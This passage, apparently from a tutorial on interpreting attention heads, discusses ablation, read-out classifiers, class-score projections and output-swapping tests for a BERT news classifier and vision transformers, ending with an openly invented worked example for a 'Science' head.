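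If recall recovers when the classifier is refit after ablation, the head was not the only source of information about the class, but it may still have carried some. Suppose two numbers in the final [CLS] vector are both 1 for Science texts and 0 for all others. The first comes from the head under study and the second from a different head. Fine-tuning gave the first a weight of 2 in the Science score and the second a weight of 0, so ablating the head lowers the Science score of Science texts by 2. A refit restores recall completely by moving the weight to the second number, even though the head carried class information and the original model relied on it.

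If refitting the classification layer after the ablation fails to restore accuracy, that is also only indirect evidence that the head carried information about the class. Without the head that marks the headline, later heads may fail to find the technical terms they need. No classification layer could then recover the class from the final vector, even though the ablated head's output never contained that information.

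The new layer can also fit noise. In *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026) cite a classical result that a simple linear classifier can fit about two randomly labelled examples per weight. With 768 weights, that is about 1,500 texts, so recall on the texts used for the refit is weak evidence that the head carries information about the class. Matched controls matter too, because recovery depends on which parts were removed. In a pruning experiment, the Bar-Ilan group removed about 94% of the weights in the classification layer and briefly retrained the rest. Accuracy was about 77% when the remaining weights connected each input to the labels it had responded to, but about 53% when the group chose the remaining weights at random.

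### Reading the class from one head

The Bar-Ilan group also tested how well a classifier performs using only one head's output. They froze the first six blocks of the image transformer and the attention in the seventh, then trained a read-out on the outputs of the seventh block's four heads, taken before the output projection. Each head supplies 64 numbers, and the read-out using all 256 reached 78.6% accuracy.

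Next, the group set all the weights in the read-out's classification layer to zero except those from one of the 256 input numbers, and recorded each label's average score for images of each class. They divided this 100 × 100 table by its largest entry, discarded entries below a threshold, and noted which labels' scores the number raised for images of the matching class. They repeated this for every number and counted how many of each head's 64 numbers raised each label's score. They assigned a label to a head if its count there was at least twice its count in any other head.

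Of the 100 labels, 74 met this rule, and the four heads received 23, 15, 15 and 21 of them. Test accuracy on a head's own labels was consistently higher with that head than with any of the other three. Changing the required ratio from 2 to anything between 1.5 and 2.5 had little effect on how many labels met the rule. In the sixth block, only 39 labels met the rule, 26 of them in one head. The whole model was also somewhat more accurate on the 74 labels, averaging 82% against 78% on the rest.

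The group tested part of this result against chance. CIFAR-100 groups its labels into 20 broader categories of five, and the first head's 23 labels included two complete categories. In 50,000 random draws of 25 labels, the average number of complete categories was 0.015. The labels assigned to a head therefore share categories far more than random labels would. But the draws fixed the number of assigned labels, so they don't show how many labels would meet the rule if the heads did not specialise at all.

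A rough calculation suggests that about 20 of the 100 labels would meet the rule by chance. Each number here responded to about 4.1 labels, so an average of $256 \times 4.1/100 \approx 10.5$ numbers responded to each label. If each of these were equally likely to be in any of the four heads, a label with ten responding numbers would meet the rule 24% of the time, and a label with eleven 16% of the time. The last block had 74 labels that met the rule, far more than chance would produce. But three of the heads in the sixth block received only four or five labels each, and chance alone would give each head about five. A better test would shuffle the 256 numbers into four random groups of 64 and count again.

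A second problem is that silencing is itself a zero ablation. Leaving out the pooling step, the read-out computes

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_h (u_c^h)^\top z^h,$$

where $u_c^h$ contains the weights from head $h$ to class $c$. It learned these weights with all four heads present. Silencing every head except $h$ removes the constant parts of the others along with their information, so the score of class $c$ loses an average of $\sum_{g \neq h} (u_c^g)^\top \mu^g$. This loss differs between classes and can make a head look good at some labels and bad at others for reasons unrelated to its own output.

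Joint training also divides the weights between duplicate heads arbitrarily. In the example of the two identical numbers, silencing would make the head with weight 0 seem uninformative, although its output is as informative as the other's. The analyst can avoid both problems by training a separate read-out on each head's output and testing it on new texts. To judge whether a head's result is unusual, the analyst can compare it with the results for the other heads of the layer and for a read-out trained on shuffled labels.

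### Few heads, many heads and few classes

Later studies from the same group suggest that heads specialise by class mainly when a few heads share many labels. In *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention*, Gross, Halevi and colleagues (2025) silenced whole heads instead of single numbers. With a threshold of 0.3, the four heads in the last block responded to an average of 37.5 labels each. With a threshold of 0.6, the assignment of labels to heads nearly matched the one based on single numbers, but Gross and colleagues warn that this agreement depends critically on tuning the threshold.

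They also trained models with 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads in the last block. Accuracy stayed between 80.6% and 81.0%, while the average number of heads responding to each label rose from 1.5 to 4.9. They conclude that models with many heads do not rely on each head having its own set of labels. In the group's first study, no head dominated accuracy on any of the ten CIFAR-10 labels. The news classifier has four classes and 12 heads per layer, so a head that alone recognises Science would be surprising.

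Tzach and colleagues applied the single-head method to the BERT that they had fine-tuned on FewRel. Each of the 12 heads in the last block responded to between 7 and 33 of the 64 labels:

| Block | Labels per head, average |
|---|---|
| 6 (last) | 20.7 |
| 5 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 6.7 |

A head counted as responding to a label if its average score for the right label exceeded 60% of the largest entry in the head's table, so a head could respond to a label and still misclassify many of its texts. The 12 heads in the last block had 248 responses between them, or nearly four heads per label, so there was a good deal of duplication. Labels with more responding heads tended to have higher accuracy. As Tzach and colleagues describe the procedure, they trained and scored the read-out on the same validation texts. Its accuracy of 64% is slightly below the full model's 66%, so it probably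 did not overfit badly.

How many labels a head seems to recognise depends heavily on the criterion. Rosner and colleagues counted a label as recognised if the read-out classified at least one of its texts correctly. By this criterion, a read-out using 64 numbers from the last attention layer of a similar model recognised about 62 of the 64 FewRel labels. But FewRel has 70 test texts per label, so random guessing would be right at least once for about 43 labels. Their results for a single number are more convincing, because the read-out recognised about 4.5 labels with an average accuracy of 36%, compared with 22% for guessing among those labels.

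Rosner and colleagues also compared the 64 numbers from one head with 64 numbers chosen at random from all 12 heads. The two sets performed almost equally well on the pre-training task of predicting hidden words. At least for words, then, the amount of information in 64 numbers seems to depend little on whether they come from the same head. Information about particular classes could still be concentrated in particular heads, but this result is a good reason to include random sets of numbers as a control.

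### What the head adds to each class score

A class may be easy to read from a head's output even though the classification layer ignores the relevant direction. Projecting the output onto the class vectors measures what actually reaches the scores. For a head in the last layer, and ignoring normalisation, its contribution to the score of class $c$ is

$$g_c^h(x) = (w_c - \bar{w})^\top W_O^h\, z^h(x),$$

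where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the class vectors. Subtracting it removes any amount that the head adds equally to all scores, since this cannot change the prediction.

The analyst then takes the head's average contribution on Science texts and subtracts its average on other texts. The difference is zero if the head pushes every text equally towards Science, and 0.8 if it adds 0.8 on Science texts and nothing on others.

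This calculation covers only a head's direct effect, so the headline-marking head would score zero, as would any head whose information reaches the classifier only through later layers. Hugging Face's BERT classifier also has a small nonlinear layer between the final [CLS] vector and the class scores, so the analyst has to approximate its effect on each text with a gradient. Chance alignment is less of a problem, because four random directions in a 768-dimensional stream would capture on average only $4/768 \approx 0.5\%$ of the variation in a head's contribution.

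In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) projected vectors from every level of image transformers onto the class vectors. They found that the image patches also develop class-specific content, and that attention and feed-forward layers contribute to it in different ways. CLIP has no learned class vectors, but an encoded caption such as "a photo of a heron" can serve as one. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) split CLIP's image encoding into contributions from each head and looked for captions that described them. Some heads contributed mainly information about shape, others about colour or location. Removing the heads associated with location improved CLIP's classification of birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, such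 as water birds on land.

However, straight directions capture only part of a head's output. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) estimated how many dimensions the head outputs occupy in several image models in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*. In the last layer of a large CLIP model, a linear method needed about 60 dimensions to account for 99% of the variation, while a method suited to curved data estimated about 19. A head with a small projection onto a class vector may therefore carry information about that class in a form that only later layers can extract.

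In *CIGMA*, Maliha and Hougen search for heads that respond to backgrounds, without describing what the heads write. For each correctly classified image, they find a small set of pixels that preserves the model's prediction when a uniform colour covers the rest. They treat these pixels as the foreground and measure how much hiding everything else changes the predicted probabilities. They score each head by how much zeroing it reduces this change, then zero the 16 highest-scoring heads.

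This way of finding the foreground is partly circular. If the model recognises a water bird by the water, the water helps preserve the prediction and may count as foreground. An ablation that made all predictions nearly uniform would also reduce the change in prediction and give the head a high score. The analyst of the news classifier can avoid the circularity by choosing the suspected cue in advance, such as the university's name in the opening line, and comparing how much hiding it changes the Science score with and without head 4. To rule out uniform predictions, the analyst can check that the model without head 4 still responds normally to the rest of the text.

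### Head Pursuit and reversing a head's sign

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) extended projection to models that answer in words. Such a model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, so the vectors for the class names can serve as class vectors. The algorithm approximates a head's outputs over many inputs by combining these vectors, adding the most useful one at each step. The head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the combination reproduces.

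They tested the ranking on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, with six image classification datasets. Reversing the sign of the 32 highest-scoring heads greatly reduced accuracy on all six. Reversing 32 random heads with the same number from each layer did much less harm. The heads selected for handwritten digits also mattered for photographed digits, and vice versa. Both groups also mattered for traffic signs, many of which contain numbers, so these heads seem to help with numbers in general. The study reports accuracy for whole datasets, so it can't show whether any head matters more for one class than for another.

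An experiment with the language model Mistral-7B comes closer to testing one class. Reversing only eight heads selected for country names noticeably lowered performance on questions whose answer was a country, more than on other questions. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler projection onto country names lowered performance equally on both groups of questions. A high projection score is therefore not enough to predict a selective effect.

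These effects are not comparable with class drops, because reversing a head's sign changes the layer's update by $-2W_O^h z^h$, twice the change from zeroing, and turns evidence for a class into evidence against it. A model that works well without the head may still fail when the head's output is reversed. But Basile and colleagues also found the opposite effect when they multiplied head outputs by five. Doing this to 32 heads selected for colours, feelings or quantities made words of the chosen kind over 60% more frequent in image captions. Reversing the sign of just 16 heads made those words almost disappear, while the captions kept more than 80% of their original quality score. Opposite effects from amplifying and reversing are better evidence that the model uses the content than the effect of removal alone.

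### Inserting the output from a text of another class

The analyst records the head's output at [CLS] on a Science text, the donor, and inserts it at [CLS] when the model reads a Business text. If the output carries the information that a text is about science, the prediction should move towards Science.

Resample ablation makes the same kind of replacement with donors from all classes mixed together. Here the analyst keeps the classes apart. For recipients of class $b$ and donors of class $a$, the effect is

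$$T_{a \to b} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s_a - s_b \mid \text{donor from } a\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,s_a - s_b \mid \text{donor from } b\,].$$

Both terms use the same recipients. A Business donor changes only what varies among Business texts, while a Science donor also changes what differs between the classes. The subtraction therefore removes most of the disturbance caused by inserting any other text's output. A head that adds the same push towards Science for every text gives $T = 0$, because all donors supply the same vector. As a check, inserting each recipient's own output must leave the scores unchanged. Matched control heads show how much the scores shift when an ordinary head's output is moved between texts.

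A shift in the scores is a better measure than the number of changed labels. The other 143 heads still process a Business text, so one head may shift the scores reliably without changing many predictions. A positive result does not show which difference between the classes caused the shift. Science donors may contain a university's name, have a typical length or be laid out like a press release, so the analyst should include Business donors that share these features.

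Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, showed why such controls matter. The study examined three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short tasks involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a further comparison. It looked for heads that passed four tests:

1. Zeroing the heads harms one kind of task more than any other.
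2. A simple classifier can read the kind of task from their outputs.
3. After zeroing, restoring the original outputs at the positions of the prompt repairs most of the damage.
4. Inserting the outputs from a prompt that asks for one operation, such as addition, into a prompt that asks for another makes the model carry out the first operation.

Groups of five heads passed the first test in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. Classifiers given the outputs of such groups identified the kind of task with 76% to 93% accuracy. Quirke ran the transfer test with full controls in about 8 of the 15 combinations that involved computation. The results include eight heads or groups of heads that had passed the first three tests, with restoration repairing at least 82% of the damage, but none of the eight passed the fourth. For five of them, the transfer had almost no effect or moved the scores in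 the wrong direction. For the other three, the scores moved about as much in the controls as in the transfer itself.

In one case, a control undercut apparent evidence that a head carried information about the operation a problem asked for. Zeroing five heads in the model Qwen lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875 nats, and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt positions reversed 82% of this drop. Inserting that head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but inserting its output from another subtraction prompt raised the same log-probability by 1.338. The head's output had changed the context in some broad way, and the choice of operation made no visible difference.

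The failures do not prove that the heads lacked transferable information. In Qwen, a direction computed from worked examples raised success on comparison tasks from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. The recipient prompt in the head experiments also specified its own operation, which the other heads could still read. A small two-layer model gave a positive result despite a competing prompt, but only for one of three training seeds and for the residual stream rather than a head. Quirke therefore claims that the four kinds of evidence can give different results in these models, but does not claim that no head carries a portable instruction.

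The result applies only partly to classifiers, because a news text contains no instruction to overrule and the head would need to carry a topic rather than an operation. But claims about what a head does most often rest on the first three tests, and here those tests failed every time to predict the result of the fourth.

### Selectivity and importance

Long before these studies, work on image classifiers had separated what a unit responds to from how much the network needs it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured the class selectivity of single units as

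$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Highly selective units turned out to be no more important to overall accuracy than unselective ones.

Zhou and colleagues were responding to this finding when they reported the drop in accuracy for each class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity directly by rewarding or penalising it during training. Networks could lose much of their selectivity without losing accuracy, but making units more selective tended to reduce accuracy.

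Both replies are compatible with the original finding. Selectivity helps predict which class ablation will harm, but a network can work just as well without selective units. An analyst therefore can't infer an attention head's importance for the Science class from a read-out, or infer what a read-out will show from the head's importance.

### Comparing with the pre-trained model

Even if the head carries class information that the model uses, fine-tuning may have created the information, its use, or both. Testing only the fine-tuned model can't show which, if either, it created. Kovaleva and colleagues compared BERT's attention patterns before and after fine-tuning and found the largest changes in the last two layers on most tasks. A head in layer 9 of 12 could therefore attend much as it did before fine-tuning, though its output could still differ.

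To test whether the head carried information about the class before fine-tuning, the analyst trains one read-out on the outputs of head 4 in the pre-trained model and another on its outputs in the fine-tuned model, using the same texts. If both recognise Science equally well, the information was there before fine-tuning. To test whether fine-tuning made the classification depend on the head, the analyst freezes the pre-trained model, trains only a new classification layer on the news texts, and ablates the head. If ablation barely changes the Science margin in the frozen model but clearly lowers it in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning created the dependence.

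This second comparison is not entirely fair, because the [CLS] vector contains little information about the topic before fine-tuning. The frozen model may fail to use head 4 because nothing gathers the head's evidence at [CLS]. Repeating the comparison with a classifier that averages the final vectors of all positions lets that evidence affect the scores without being gathered at [CLS] first. Both versions should also reach reasonable accuracy.

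An untrained network is a more basic control. Rosner and colleagues found that a randomly initialised BERT predicted only about two FewRel labels, no matter how many numbers they left switched on.

### Applying the tests to the Science head

Suppose the analyst runs all these tests on head 4 of layer 9 and gets the following invented results. The ablation now uses a class-balanced mean instead of zeros, and the read-outs trained on a single head distinguish Science texts from all others.

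| Measurement | Head 4 of layer 9 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Science recall, head replaced by its mean | 76.0% | 88.0% (intact model) |
| Science recall after refitting the classification layer | 85.6% | 88.4% (intact model, refitted) |
| AUC of a read-out trained on the head's output | 0.83 | 0.70 (average of the layer's other heads) |
| Average direct contribution to the Science score | 0.42 on Science texts | 0.02 on other texts |
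| Change in Science minus Business score on Business texts | +0.58 with Science donors | +0.02 with Business donors |
| AUC of the same read-out in the pre-trained model | 0.79 | 0.70 (average of the layer's other heads) |

Mean ablation reduces the class drop from 16.8 to 12.0 points, so a constant push cannot fully explain the drop. Both figures are consistent with a head that adds about 0.6 to the Science margin on Science texts and nothing on other texts, because replacing the head's output with the balanced mean restores a quarter of that 0.6.

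Refitting the classification layer reduces the gap from 12.0 points to 2.8, so the final vectors contain other evidence for Science that the original layer did not fully use. The head's output distinguishes Science from the other classes better than its neighbours' outputs do. The model uses this difference, since the direct contribution and the transfer both depend on the class. Most of the class information was present before fine-tuning, but the model probably learned to rely on the head during fine-tuning, because ablating it in the frozen pre-trained model with a new classification layer lowers the Science margin by only 0.05.

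The analyst still has to find out what the head responds to. The 56% of Science donors that name a university in the opening line raise the Science score relative to Business by an average of 0.95, while the others raise it by 0.10. When the analyst replaces the university's name with "a group" and records the donors' outputs again, the effect of the first set falls to 0.15. Business donors that mention a university raise the Science score by 0.80.

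The ablation shows the same split. Of the 250 Science test texts, 140 name a university in the opening line, and the model classifies 28 fewer of these correctly when the mean replaces the head's output. For the other 110, it classifies only 2 fewer correctly. The class drop of 12.0 points is therefore an average of a 20.0-point drop on texts that name a university in the opening line and a 1.8-point drop on the rest.
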